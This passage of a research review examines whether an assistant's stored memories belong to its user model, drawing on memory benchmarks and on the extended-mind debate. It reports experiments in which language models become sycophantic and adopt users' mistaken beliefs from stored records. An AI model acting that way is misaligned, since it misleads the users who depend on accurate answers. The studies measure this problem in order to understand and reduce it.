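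The current conversation can also reduce the effect of a record. Pulipaka and colleagues placed questions that required a stored memory at the end of longer conversations on the same topic. Compared with single questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 26% to 46%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 52% to 70%. The rates rose less when the earlier turns were about something else. The researchers suggest that a conversation on the same topic already contains related information, so the model relies less on the store. If a user has been discussing pasta for ten minutes, the model may treat her as someone who eats pasta, even if a stored record shows that she avoids it.

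The model is sometimes right to give a record less weight. If she says in June that a doctor has ruled out the allergy, the model should follow her rather than the March entry.

### Editing a profile and watching the activations

The studies above compare records with replies but don't examine the activations in between. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) examines those activations in a film recommender. One language model writes a profile of each user from their reviews. A second, by default the small model GPT-2, reads the profile along with a film's title or description, then predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5.

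Mamie and van den Bergh rewrote a profile in stages, from a fan of romantic comedies to a fan of crime thrillers, and the language model's activations shifted smoothly with each edit. To test whether the activations reflected taste, the researchers labelled 1,500 users by the main genre of the films each had reviewed. Groups of similar activations followed the wording of the profiles and matched the genre labels no better than chance. A linear probe identified the genre for 44.9% of users, whereas always guessing romance would have been right for 53.0%.

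So a change in a profile's text can change the activations even if the network hasn't formed a representation of the person's taste. Two profiles that describe the same taste in different words may produce quite different activations. However, the study doesn't show where the information about taste was lost. The labels came from the reviews, and the profiles may have left out the user's favourite genre before the network read them. A classifier trained on the profile text alone, like Garg's, would help show whether they did.

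The edits also changed the predictions, but not in the way a user would want. The first edit raised predicted ratings by about 0.2 points for romance, action and crime films alike. Directly steering the activations raised the probe's estimated probability that the user preferred crime films from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of crime films changed by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the recommender's training, which used only films that users had chosen to watch and review. The recommender could do well by learning which users give high ratings and which films receive them. In a test that mixed one film a user had liked with 99 they had never reviewed, it ranked the liked film no better than chance. The result shows that an edit can change a system's activations and output without making the system treat the person more suitably. ChatGPT and Claude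 may not treat a profile this way, because their language models are much larger and were trained differently.

### Stored beliefs and undue agreement

The clearest evidence that records change an assistant's replies comes from research on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user when it shouldn't.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST from 598 questions about science, medicine and morals. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user holds a mistaken view, such as that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant politely corrects it. The researchers then asked the question in three conditions: with no history, with the full conversation, and with the records that a memory system extracted from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that changed to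 the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for moral questions.

| Language model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On scientific and medical questions the effect was much smaller, and no rate exceeded 14.4%.

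Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to extraction, which tends to keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate of sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or firmly opposed it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake. Replacing Mem0's extracted facts with a prose summary of what both speakers said reduced sycophancy from 41.0% to 12.8%. The prompt also mattered, as the full conversation produced more sycophancy under the prompt normally used for memories (21.4%) than under a minimal prompt (12.6%).

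A record that the user thinks adenine pairs with uracil in DNA may describe her accurately, and it could help the assistant explain the difference between DNA and RNA. The assistant makes a mistake when it treats her belief as evidence about DNA, so a high sycophancy rate doesn't mean that the store represents the user badly.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophancy in DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3% in a preliminary experiment without a memory store. The researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and put a sentence before each one in which the user recalls the wrong answer. The starting rate of 24.3% is how often the model gave the misleading answer when nobody had suggested it, so it does not really measure agreement with the user.

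Their main experiments did use memory systems. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the misleading answer 18.7% of the time with no memory, 32.7% with the full earlier dialogue, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven ways of storing and retrieving it. In these experiments, the earlier dialogue accounted for most of the increase, whereas in MIST the full conversation had much less effect than the extracted records. One likely reason is that MIST's conversations included the assistant's corrections. When Bensal and colleagues instead used an assistant that agreed with the user, sycophancy on moral questions with the full conversation rose from 6.1% to 15.5%.

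Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the relevant memory had reached the language model. For three of the memory systems, used with the small model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after successful retrieval. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only when appropriate made it better at following evidence that conflicted with a memory, at least when it had the full dialogue. But the instruction also lowered its accuracy by 13 to 21 points on requests that called for personalisation.

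PersistBench has the highest failure rates. The median model was sycophantic in about 97% of cases on 200 questions that called for an objective answer, with a related belief or personal trait in memory. The researchers had again searched for cases likely to cause failure. Five of the models also answered the questions without memories, and their average rate fell to about 30%. That figure may still be too high, because the judge saw the memories and could mistake an answer that happened to match them for sycophancy.

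All the users in these studies were synthetic, and newer models may do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's assistants behave. The causal result is more secure, because the researchers kept the question and the language model fixed, changed what the model received about the user, and got different replies.

### Why influence is not enough

These experiments show that stored records can guide behaviour, but the behaviour test also requires them to affect how the system adapts to the user. If a model gives a wrong answer about DNA because the user's record contains that false belief, the record has influenced the answer, but the model has not adapted to her in any useful sense. The picnic requests that Feng and colleagues used are better evidence of adaptation, because a good reply had to suit the person.

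Even useful influence doesn't make a text part of a user model, since any text in the context can have it. Suppose that the June context contains one of these instead of the line about the user's allergy:

- an instruction from the developer never to put wheat in a recipe
- an article about gluten-free cooking that she pasted in by mistake

The developer's instruction and the article could each lead to the same wheat-free dinners, though neither is about the user. In Xiang and colleagues' preliminary experiment, one sentence typed before a question also changed the answers without any lasting record of a user.

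The allergy record and the instruction have different effects when she asks about other things. If she asks whether a beer is safe for her, or how to order in a restaurant in Rome, the record is relevant but a rule about recipes doesn't apply. If she asks for a cake recipe for a colleague's party that she won't attend, the instruction still excludes wheat, although the record gives no reason to. Language models often get this last kind of case wrong. On the PersistBench cases where a model might apply the user's traits to somebody else, the average failure rate was 45%.

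Instructions and descriptions can also overlap. An instruction to treat this user as someone with a gluten allergy, whatever she asks about, has much the same effect as the record of her allergy. By the tests used here, it could reasonably count as part of a user model, even though it is phrased as a command.

### What exchanging two users' records would add

A swap test looks for this wider pattern. It exchanges two users' stored records, keeps the language model and the questions fixed, and checks whether the assistant's behaviour follows the records. For users $a$ and $b$ with stores $M_a$ and $M_b$, the effect on a question $q$ is

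$$\Delta(q) = D\big(\text{replies to } q \text{ with } M_a,\; \text{replies to } q \text{ with } M_b\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much the replies differ beyond the normal variation between repeated answers. What matters is how $\Delta(q)$ varies across many unrelated questions.

Suppose the woman with the allergy, who now lives in Austin and likes short answers, swaps records with a man in Leeds who bakes sourdough and likes detail. The assistant should then suggest wheat-free food to him, give him times for Texas, and explain compound interest briefly. It should still tell both that Lima is the capital of Peru. A single instruction would change only one of these replies. A list of instructions might cover them all, so the test should include questions that no record mentions, such as whether modelling clay is safe for a toddler who shares the allergy. If the swap also changes those answers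 appropriately, that would show that the record supports predictions.

If two users' stored records were swapped between their accounts and the replies followed the records, that would not show where the user model is. If the store supplies everything user-specific in the context, the replies have to follow the records, because the network receives the same text as before under a different account. Someone who thinks the user model is only inside the network would predict this too. A swap could, however, reveal information that stays with the account, such as an adapter trained on one user's chats.

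### Studies that come close

As a control, Pulipaka and colleagues took a sample of 50 cases and replaced the memories in each with those from another case, keeping the question the same. Sycophancy rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the failures. But the researchers had designed each question to fit its original memories, so almost any replacement would have been less relevant. They also didn't test whether the replies began to fit the new memories.

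*PRIME* (2025) replaced a user's profile with that of a similar, moderately similar or dissimilar user, and performance fell on every measure. It swapped each user's adapter along with the profile text, so the drop can't be attributed to the stored text alone. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) avoided this problem by combining the personas and memory stores of two simulated agents in all four ways and comparing the results on 105 measures of behaviour. Both agents that had one agent's persona and the other's memories differed clearly from the original agent with an authoritarian persona, so neither that agent's persona nor its memories alone reproduced its behaviour. However, those memories were of the agents' own experiences, not records about a user.

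*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of what a swap measures. The system it tests assigns news articles to categories using six earlier articles from the user's history, which a trained adapter compresses into eight vectors for the language model.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
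| None, using a system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a randomly chosen person's lowered performance by 10.1 points, but some of that drop may reflect the change in topics rather than anything the system had learned about the individual. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, without any article text, a random swap still lowered performance by 8.7 points. For users whose histories had not been used to train the adapter, their own history outperformed a similar user's by 0.65 points, a difference within the margin of error.

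Romanova and colleagues also trained the system with each user permanently paired with a similar user's history. Its accuracy reached 78.9%, almost as high as with the correct histories, and fell to 76.1% when they restored users' own histories. The system may have learned to use the wrong history as a label for the user, while storing information about that user in the adapter's weights. Romanova and colleagues can't rule out that it learned from the other person's topics instead. If it did use the history as a label, its behaviour could depend closely on a record that described someone else.

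People tend to sort news in similar ways, and most would put a story about a budget vote under politics. A user's own records might have a larger advantage over a similar stranger's if they covered allergies, relatives and past addresses.

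## The extended-mind case for counting the store

The internal-only view treats stored records only as evidence, but it also predicts that an assistant's behaviour can follow them, so counting the store as part of the user model requires an argument about what makes something part of a model. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes the best-known argument of this kind. It concerns human minds, and argues that some of a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the head.

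### Otto's notebook

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was there before she called it to mind, just as people believe many things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what memory did for Inga.

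This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside a person's head is part of that person's thinking while it does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside. A notebook can qualify by doing the same work as a brain, even if it doesn't resemble one.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her this way, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark argues that it explains nothing about Otto either, because he uses his notebook so habitually.

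### The assistant in Otto's position

When this argument is applied to an AI assistant's records, the assistant corresponds to Otto and the user to the museum. The assistant relies on the line about gluten, which is about the user, as Otto relies on his notebook entry about the museum.

This differs from the more familiar idea that a phone or chatbot extends its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a customer's favourite restaurant might hold the customer's beliefs about his own favourite meals. Similarly, if the user stopped keeping track of which foods were safe and always asked the assistant, the store might become part of *her* mind. Whether it is part of the assistant's model of her is a separate question, since the assistant could regularly use records she never looks at.

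Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs. An assistant with two users is a real case of this kind. The same language model serves both users, and before either starts a conversation, the only relevant difference may be in their stored records.

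A supporter of the internal-only view can reply that the twins' brains differ once they read their notebooks, and that this difference sends them to different streets. Likewise, the network's activations differ after it reads different records. That is true, but it doesn't settle what was true before the reading. Clark and Chalmers point out that Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, because the information is available when she needs it. By that standard, the line about gluten could be part of a user model on a night in May when the user isn't talking to the assistant.

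### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful piece of text as part of someone's mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant availability:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts an entry as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

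Clark and Chalmers consider the last condition arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also think that whether stored information counts as a belief is a matter of degree. If someone often acts without checking a personal organiser, or says "I don't know" when the answer is in it, its contents count less clearly as beliefs.

The table applies these conditions to three kinds of record. It assumes that the software loads the profile into every conversation, as Claude's legacy design did outside projects, and that the assistant searches the archive only when the user refers to an earlier chat.

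| Condition | Saved fact | Synthesised profile | Searchable chat archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Depends on whether the software always supplies it or has to search for it | Passes | Mostly fails |
| Easy access | Passes once it is in the context | Passes for whatever the profile includes | Weak, because a search must find the passage and the language model must interpret it |
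| Automatic endorsement | Usually passes, unless something suggests that the fact is out of date | Usually passes, though inferred traits deserve more doubt | Weak, because an old remark shows only what the user said then |
| Past endorsement | Passes loosely if the assistant judged the fact worth saving | Passes loosely, since the software drew the conclusions | Fails if nothing has assessed the remarks |

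The profile does best because it is always in the context when the assistant replies. The language model may still fail to act on it, as it often did in Feng and colleagues' tests, but the user doesn't have to prompt the assistant to look it up. The archive can be like a notebook that Otto leaves at home unless someone mentions it. If a request for dinners doesn't mention earlier chats, the assistant may not search the archive and may suggest recipes with wheat.

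The two-step description also fits the archive better than it fits Otto. A language model might write that it should check earlier chats for dietary restrictions, search them, and then answer. The extra step helps explain which recipes the model suggests, because it sometimes skips that step and suggests different ones.

Slow access can still count as easy access. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has an unusually slow connection to the rest of her mind, and say that she clearly believes what she can recall. They are more reluctant to say this of someone who needs a psychotherapist to recover the information. The remark about a bakery that would make the user "ill for days" falls somewhere between these cases. A good search might find it, and the language model might infer its meaning, but a query about dinners could easily miss it.

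### Records that the assistant should question

Automatic endorsement appears to conflict with the updating test. Clark writes that if Otto noticed someone tampering with his notebook and became cautious about it, the notebook would stop being part of his cognitive system. An assistant often has reason for similar caution. If a user asks about utilities in Austin, it should question the record that says she lives in Seattle. On a strict reading, the record would then stop counting because the assistant had correctly questioned it, but would still meet the condition if the assistant kept recommending bakeries in Seattle.

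A looser reading avoids this result. Clark's later version requires only that Otto "more-or-less automatically" accept what he retrieves, about as readily as he would accept a clear memory. Inga would doubt even an address she clearly remembered if she saw a sign saying that the museum had moved, but nobody would conclude that her memory was not part of her mind. An assistant can likewise question one record for a particular reason and rely on the others. If it routinely doubted its records, for example by asking the user to confirm her allergy before every recipe, the allergy record would prompt a question but would not guide its choice of food.

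What the assistant accepts also matters. A user's record may show that she holds a mistaken belief about DNA, but a language model that adopts the belief has accepted more than the fact that she holds it. The sycophancy that Bensal and colleagues measured is therefore poor evidence of the endorsement that Clark and Chalmers had in mind.

Clark reports a related worry from the philosopher Kim Sterelny: notebooks are in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so people have reasons to be vigilant about their notebooks that don't apply to their own memories. Clark answers that what matters is how much someone guards against deception in practice, and that people often rely on what they see without checking it. Memory stores are exposed in the same way, since a user can edit her records or paste in her brother's by mistake. A language model therefore should not accept every record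 without question.

Whether the assistant endorsed an entry in the past seems less important for a user model. If a user types "vegetarian" into a settings page, the entry can guide the assistant's replies as well as one the assistant wrote itself, even though the assistant has never assessed the claim. The user also usually knows her diet better than the assistant does.

### Availability as a time limit

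Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the first two conditions into an engineering requirement. They argue that a store is constantly and directly available to an AI agent if the agent can consult it at each step of its reasoning without much delay. They express the limit as

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the number of lookups the agent can afford per step, $\beta$ is the largest share of total time that memory may take, $r$ is the time for a reasoning step, and $c$ is the time for a lookup. Suppose a step takes one second and memory may take a tenth of the total. A cloud service that needs 312 milliseconds per lookup allows only 0.36 lookups per step. A store running inside the agent's own program, which needs about 0.12 milliseconds, allows around 950.

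In a test of whether speed affects what an agent does, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted 24 security alerts, 12 of which were reworded duplicates. The models could see only the last four exchanges. Before the agent investigated an alert, ordinary code checked the store for an earlier investigation of it. Each turn included six alerts and allowed 100 milliseconds for these checks, and only the delay varied.

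| How the agent used the store | Redundant investigations (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Lookups with no added delay | 0.0 |
| 5 ms delay | 0.0 |
| 15 ms delay | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms delay | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms delay | 6.2 |
| 110 ms delay | 7.2 |
| Stored records supplied once, at the start of each turn | 0.4–0.6 |

The store would have given the same answers at every speed, but the agent repeated work because it ran out of time to query it. When a lookup took 110 milliseconds, even one exceeded the time allowed, and the models recognised only about five of the duplicates unaided. The size of the effect depends on the time limit the researchers chose. When they raised it to 500 milliseconds for GPT-5-nano, redundant investigations at the slowest speed fell to 1.6. Khan also develops the fast store used in the experiments.

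Khan and Lipizzi concede that speed only makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's memory. Whether it becomes part of that memory depends on how developers set up the agent to use it. Their evidence is a trip-planning task in which a user mentioned five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, and later asked for a list of them. The agents had a fast store and wrote up to 17 records, but read it only once, retrieving at most eight records, some of them near-duplicates. They recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 constraints on average, even though every missing constraint was in the store.

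The trip task comes close to a user record, but it lasted only one conversation and didn't involve a profile. The speed limit matters little for an ordinary request about dinner, because one lookup delays the reply by only 110 milliseconds, and supplying the records once per turn worked almost as well as checking at every step. Khan and Lipizzi themselves classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory, which can be slower than working memory. Speed would matter more for an agent that bought groceries and checked each of 60 products against the user's allergies. The point about wiring applies to all assistants, since a fast store doesn't help if the software never checks it.

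### When the language model thinks it already knows

A language model can also bypass a store that it has been told to use. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) compares an agent's context to a page, so an agent with a large store must find the right page to read. With $N$ pages in random order, finding it takes $(N+1)/2$ attempts on average. With an index in which each entry leads to $b$ others, finding it takes at most about $\log_b N + 1$ attempts. When GPT-4o-mini looked up random codes among 500 items, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index.

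The model did much worse with encyclopedia facts and a two-level index. Its accuracy fell from 90% with 100 items to 27% with 200. In most trials with 200 items, it never opened a page of facts and produced answers from its training until it used up its text allowance. Mainen concludes that a store extends an agent's cognition only if the agent consults it and treats it as authoritative. But familiar content can't fully explain the failures, because the model scored 100% on the same 200 facts with a one-level index. Mainen also tested the newer GPT-5.4, but only on random codes.

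The weights contain nothing about most users' allergies, so in this respect a user's records are more like the random codes. But the weights do contain information about people in general. If a language model has to decide whether to search the records, it may suggest pasta without checking them, because most people can eat it. A famous user's records could be more like an encyclopedia entry, since the model might rely on what it learned about her in training even where her records differ.

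### Who opens the notebook

Clark has also considered the question directly for language models. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy using GPT-3.5 and a database of 58 of his publications. An app searches the database for passages similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. Whether it finds a small detail can depend on how it divides the text. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched single paragraphs, but the relevant passage didn't come up when it searched whole sections. A search of stored chats could miss a passing remark in a long chat in the same way.

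Smart and colleagues raise two doubts about comparing Digital Andy with Otto. One is that GPT-3.5 already contained a good deal of information about Clark, and answered some questions well without the database when told to impersonate him. They argue that this wouldn't matter as long as the retrieved text affected the replies. Inga could likewise use a notebook even if she remembered the address. The problem hardly arises for private facts about a user.

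Their other doubt concerns agency. Otto opens his own notebook, but GPT-3.5 receives whatever the app has found. One could as easily say that the language model is part of the app's extended processing as that the app is part of the model's. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although they note that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much the problem matters. They say the problem would not arise if the language model itself decided when to search.

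For user records, this requirement conflicts with constant availability. A profile that the software loads every time is always available, but the language model doesn't initiate the retrieval. Having the model initiate searches of an archive solves the agency problem, but it may fail to search.

The agency requirement may be too strict. People recall most of what they remember without choosing to, as when a smell brings back a childhood kitchen. Smart and colleagues also allow that Otto's beliefs might survive if a helper looked things up for him and anticipated what he needed, which is roughly what retrieval software is designed to do.

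The problem disappears if the whole assistant, rather than the language model, is in Otto's position, because the assistant then starts the search no matter which of its components does so. But the store is already one of those components, so counting it doesn't extend the assistant. This leaves open whether the store is part of the assistant's user model.

### Connected to a process or part of it

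The main objection to the extended mind is that being connected to something doesn't make an object part of it. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake of treating a connected object as a part the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerves that lead to a muscle make it contract, for example, but are not part of the muscle. Wahlster made much the same point about user models with his example of the tomato and cheese.

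The objection succeeds against the claim that retrieval makes the store part of the language model, because retrieval changes the network's input and leaves the network unchanged.

Clark replies that the notebook has a cognitive role within the larger system that includes Otto. He says he never claimed it was cognitive by itself, any more than a single neuron is. *“Defending the Bounds of Cognition” Revisited 2* (2010), a blog post, quotes him as finding it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether one part of such a system, a neuron or a pencil, is itself cognitive. In the abstract of his direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication".

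Clark's reply is convincing on this point, because the argument about Otto rests on the notebook doing the same job as Inga's memory, not just on its connection to Otto. The four conditions describe when a notebook can do that job. The argument then depends on how precisely one describes the job. Adams and Aizawa say that one first needs a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and admit that psychology has no established one. Their own proposal requires content whose meaning doesn't come from convention, which favours the internal-only view. They also argue that brains process information differently from devices such as phones and DVD players. Clark prefers a coarse description, under which it is enough that a person usually trusts the information and that it guides reasoning and behaviour in roughly the normal way.

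Clark and Chalmers could compare Otto with Inga, whose memory everyone accepts as part of her mind. Today's assistants have no obvious counterpart to Inga, because their language models don't normally keep internal memories of individual users. The closest would be an assistant with a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each user.

### Whether the argument needs minds

The comparison with adapters doesn't require deciding whether assistants have minds. Clark's argument draws on functionalism, which Wheeler explains as the theory that something is a particular kind of mental state because of its role in a system, not what it is made of. One can define a user model by its role without claiming that the role is mental. Smart and colleagues similarly suggest that readers who doubt that language models think can replace "cognitive" with "computational" throughout. Khan and Lipizzi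 also say that their measurements don't depend on the philosophy.

A parity principle for user models might be that if information about a user would count as part of the model when held in the weights, it should also count when held in an external store that does the same job. Suppose a developer trains an adapter on a user's chats, so that the assistant avoids wheat in her recipes and warns her about beer without any record in the context. Supporters of the internal-only view accept weights as part of a user model, so they should accept the adapter. If a stored line leads to the same recipes and the same warning, they need a reason other than its location to exclude it. Location is an awkward reason because a company with millions of users would probably keep each adapter in a file too, and load it only when its user returned.

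They could point to a difference in function instead. An adapter affects the network's processing directly, whereas the network has to interpret a retrieved line and may not use it. The adapter might therefore influence more replies, or influence them more consistently. Researchers could measure this by giving the same assistant the same information in each form. A large difference would weaken the case for counting the store, but the reason would be the store's weaker or less consistent influence on replies.

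This version of the argument reaches a more modest conclusion than Clark and Chalmers did. It would make the store part of a user model in Wahlster and Kobsa's sense, which they applied to programs that nobody thought had beliefs. It wouldn't show that the assistant believes anything about the user or knows her as a friend does. It will not persuade someone who thinks that only a mind can have a model of a person.

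The extended-mind argument does not make the store the whole user model. Clark and Chalmers defend Otto's belief partly because it gives the simplest explanation of what he does, and the same standard can apply to an assistant. The stored line explains why the assistant kept avoiding wheat from March to October, through dozens of conversations and perhaps a change of language model. An explanation of why it also warned her about soy sauce must include what the network inferred from that line.

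## The case that only weights and activations count

The case for the internal-only view can start with the warning about soy sauce, which the network inferred from a line that mentions only gluten. On this view, such inference is what makes something a model of a person, and only the weights and activations carry it out.

The view is strongest when it doesn't depend on location. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) agree with Clark and Chalmers that the skull is not an important boundary in itself. They point out that digestion can happen outside an animal's body, as when a spider injects enzymes into its prey. They think cognition could have happened outside the body too, but that the processes in notebooks and other tools differ too much from those in brains to count as cognition.

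They also do not accept that similar behaviour settles the matter. A program could pass for a person by storing every sensible conversation and looking up the next line, but they deny that this lookup would be a cognitive process. A supporter of the internal-only view can likewise grant that a stored line and an adapter lead to the same dinner suggestions, and still deny that both are models of the user.

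### Definitions and arguments

Many researchers place the user model in the activations without arguing that memory stores should be excluded. Choi and colleagues at Transluce defined user models over activations because they wanted to read and change the assumptions behind a reply. Their definition suits that purpose and doesn't rule out counting a memory store as part of a user model.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, come closer to an argument. In their example, a user says she has been taking a new medication for two weeks. She may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress or thinking of stopping, and a record of her words doesn't show which. Their system, PUMA, therefore estimates the user's hidden state and predicts how each possible reply would change it. They write that existing systems either have no such model or have a poor substitute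 that can't predict.

But PUMA doesn't fit the internal-only view well either. Luo and colleagues don't identify its user state with a language model's weights or activations. That state also holds no concrete facts, such as a user's diet, which would go into PUMA's separate long-term memory. Luo and colleagues describe the contents of this memory as evidence, but they also count the memory as one of three parts of the system's representation of the user.

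The fuller arguments come mostly from philosophers writing about human memory, and they need some adjustment before they apply to assistants.

### Text that does nothing until the network reads it

A line of text in an external memory store computes nothing, and when the assistant isn't reading it, it makes no predictions about the user and has no effect on anything. One might argue that it therefore can't be a model of the user, because a model has to do something.

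Weights are numbers in a file, and they are just as idle until a processor multiplies activations by them. If idleness disqualifies the line about gluten, it also disqualifies an adapter trained on the user's chats. A supporter could say that only activations count, since they exist only while the network is running, but would then have to drop the claim that weights count.

A better version of the argument is that the weights determine how the network handles every input, whereas the line in the memory store is only one of the inputs. This difference is real, but it's not obvious that something has to handle inputs to be a model. A map of Leeds is still a map when it's in a drawer. A supporter of the argument can answer that a map is a model for the people who read it, and that the assistant's user model has to be a model for the assistant. That answer depends on what gives a record its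 meaning, which is the subject of Adams and Aizawa's main argument.

### One record, several language models

Different language models can draw different conclusions from the same text, so the text alone doesn't determine what an assistant will expect of a user. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models the same conversation histories, averaging about 26,000 tokens, and asked multiple-choice questions about each user, such as how a preference had changed or what to recommend. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 36.8% correctly, the 4-billion-parameter model 48.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter model 53.3%.

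These scores don't show that the three models formed different pictures of the same person. Larger models do better on most tests, so the smallest may have formed a vaguer picture or been worse at choosing answers.

Even if the pictures did differ, human memory varies in the same way. A man who can't remember his neighbour's name in the supermarket may recall it when he sees her front door. Only the cue has changed, and we still count the memory trace as part of his memory of her all along.

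The argument would also exclude the weights, because the same weights produce different predictions when they process different users' records. Activations don't determine the predictions on their own either, since another network would process the same numbers differently. The argument therefore shows that the stored text isn't the *whole* user model, but it doesn't show that the text isn't part of one.

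### Meaning that depends on readers

Adams and Aizawa hold that a cognitive process must involve underived content, which is content a state has without anyone assigning it. The words in Otto's notebook have only derived content, because they get their meaning from the conventions of English. No such convention makes a pattern in Inga's brain mean that the museum is on 53rd Street. Philosophers disagree about where underived content comes from. Fred Dretske's theory, for example, is that a state means something if its function in the system is to indicate that thing.

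By this standard, the entry in Otto's notebook is not a belief, and the word "vegetarian" in a user's records is not part of anyone's thinking about her. The word has its meaning only because English speakers use it to describe people who eat no meat.

Clark replies that people think with conventional symbols too. Someone solving a logic problem may picture two overlapping circles, and the overlap stands for shared members only by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that this confuses how a mental image came about with what gives it its meaning. Nobody could have pictured a car before cars were invented, but that doesn't mean the mental picture gets its meaning from convention.

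Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and interpret them later. He thinks everyone would count these images as part of Martian memory, even before a Martian reads them. If so, stored words should count as part of memory when they connect in the right way to states with underived content. Adams and Aizawa allow that a cognitive process can include some elements without underived content. But they insist that a process with no underived content is not cognitive, and a text file considered alone has none.

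The argument favours activations only if activations have underived content, which is disputed. A person who knew no language and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up symbol after symbol without ever learning what any of them stood for, and a network trained on text may seem to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, are not in this position, though they don't claim that such models understand anything. They require an internal state to carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and to have acquired the function of carrying that information through selection, for which training can be enough.

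Rhee (2026) thinks, in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that any reference in a language model is derivative. People refer to things by seeing them, remembering them and talking about them. Their writing preserves traces of this, which training turns into numerical relations in the network. If Rhee is right, activations and stored text both get their meaning from people, so it's unclear why only the activations should count.

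A supporter of the internal-only view could borrow Adams and Aizawa's reply about the car. The network's states may have acquired their meaning from human language, but no convention now determines what a pattern of activations in Llama stands for. This is a reasonable answer to Rhee, but it still needs an account of what that meaning consists in, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

User models also may not need underived content at all. Adams and Aizawa proposed that requirement as a condition on cognition. Rich decided what the symbols in Grundy's entries about John Greene meant, so the requirement would imply that Grundy, one of the first user modelling programs, had no user model. The requirement is a better reason to deny that Otto's notebook contains beliefs than to deny that an assistant's records belong to a user model.

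### The store as a tool

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, explains Otto's behaviour while leaving the notebook outside his mind. On this embedded view, thinking depends heavily on things around the thinker, but those things are not parts of the thinking. For example, a man whose best friend is the only other living thing in a room can find her by looking for signs of life, without keeping a detailed picture of the room in his head. The room makes his task easier, but we don't need to count it as part of his mind.

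An assistant could depend on its store in the same way, and that would explain the recipes just as well as the extended view does. Rupert appeals to a principle of conservatism, which favours the less radical of two theories when they explain the facts equally well.

He also argues that counting outside stores as beliefs would give people far too many beliefs. Anyone with a phone can easily get a listed number from directory assistance and will believe the answer. By three of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers set, that person already has beliefs about every listed number. The fourth condition rules this out by requiring that the person endorsed the information in the past, but endorsement happens inside the head, so what happens there still has a special status.

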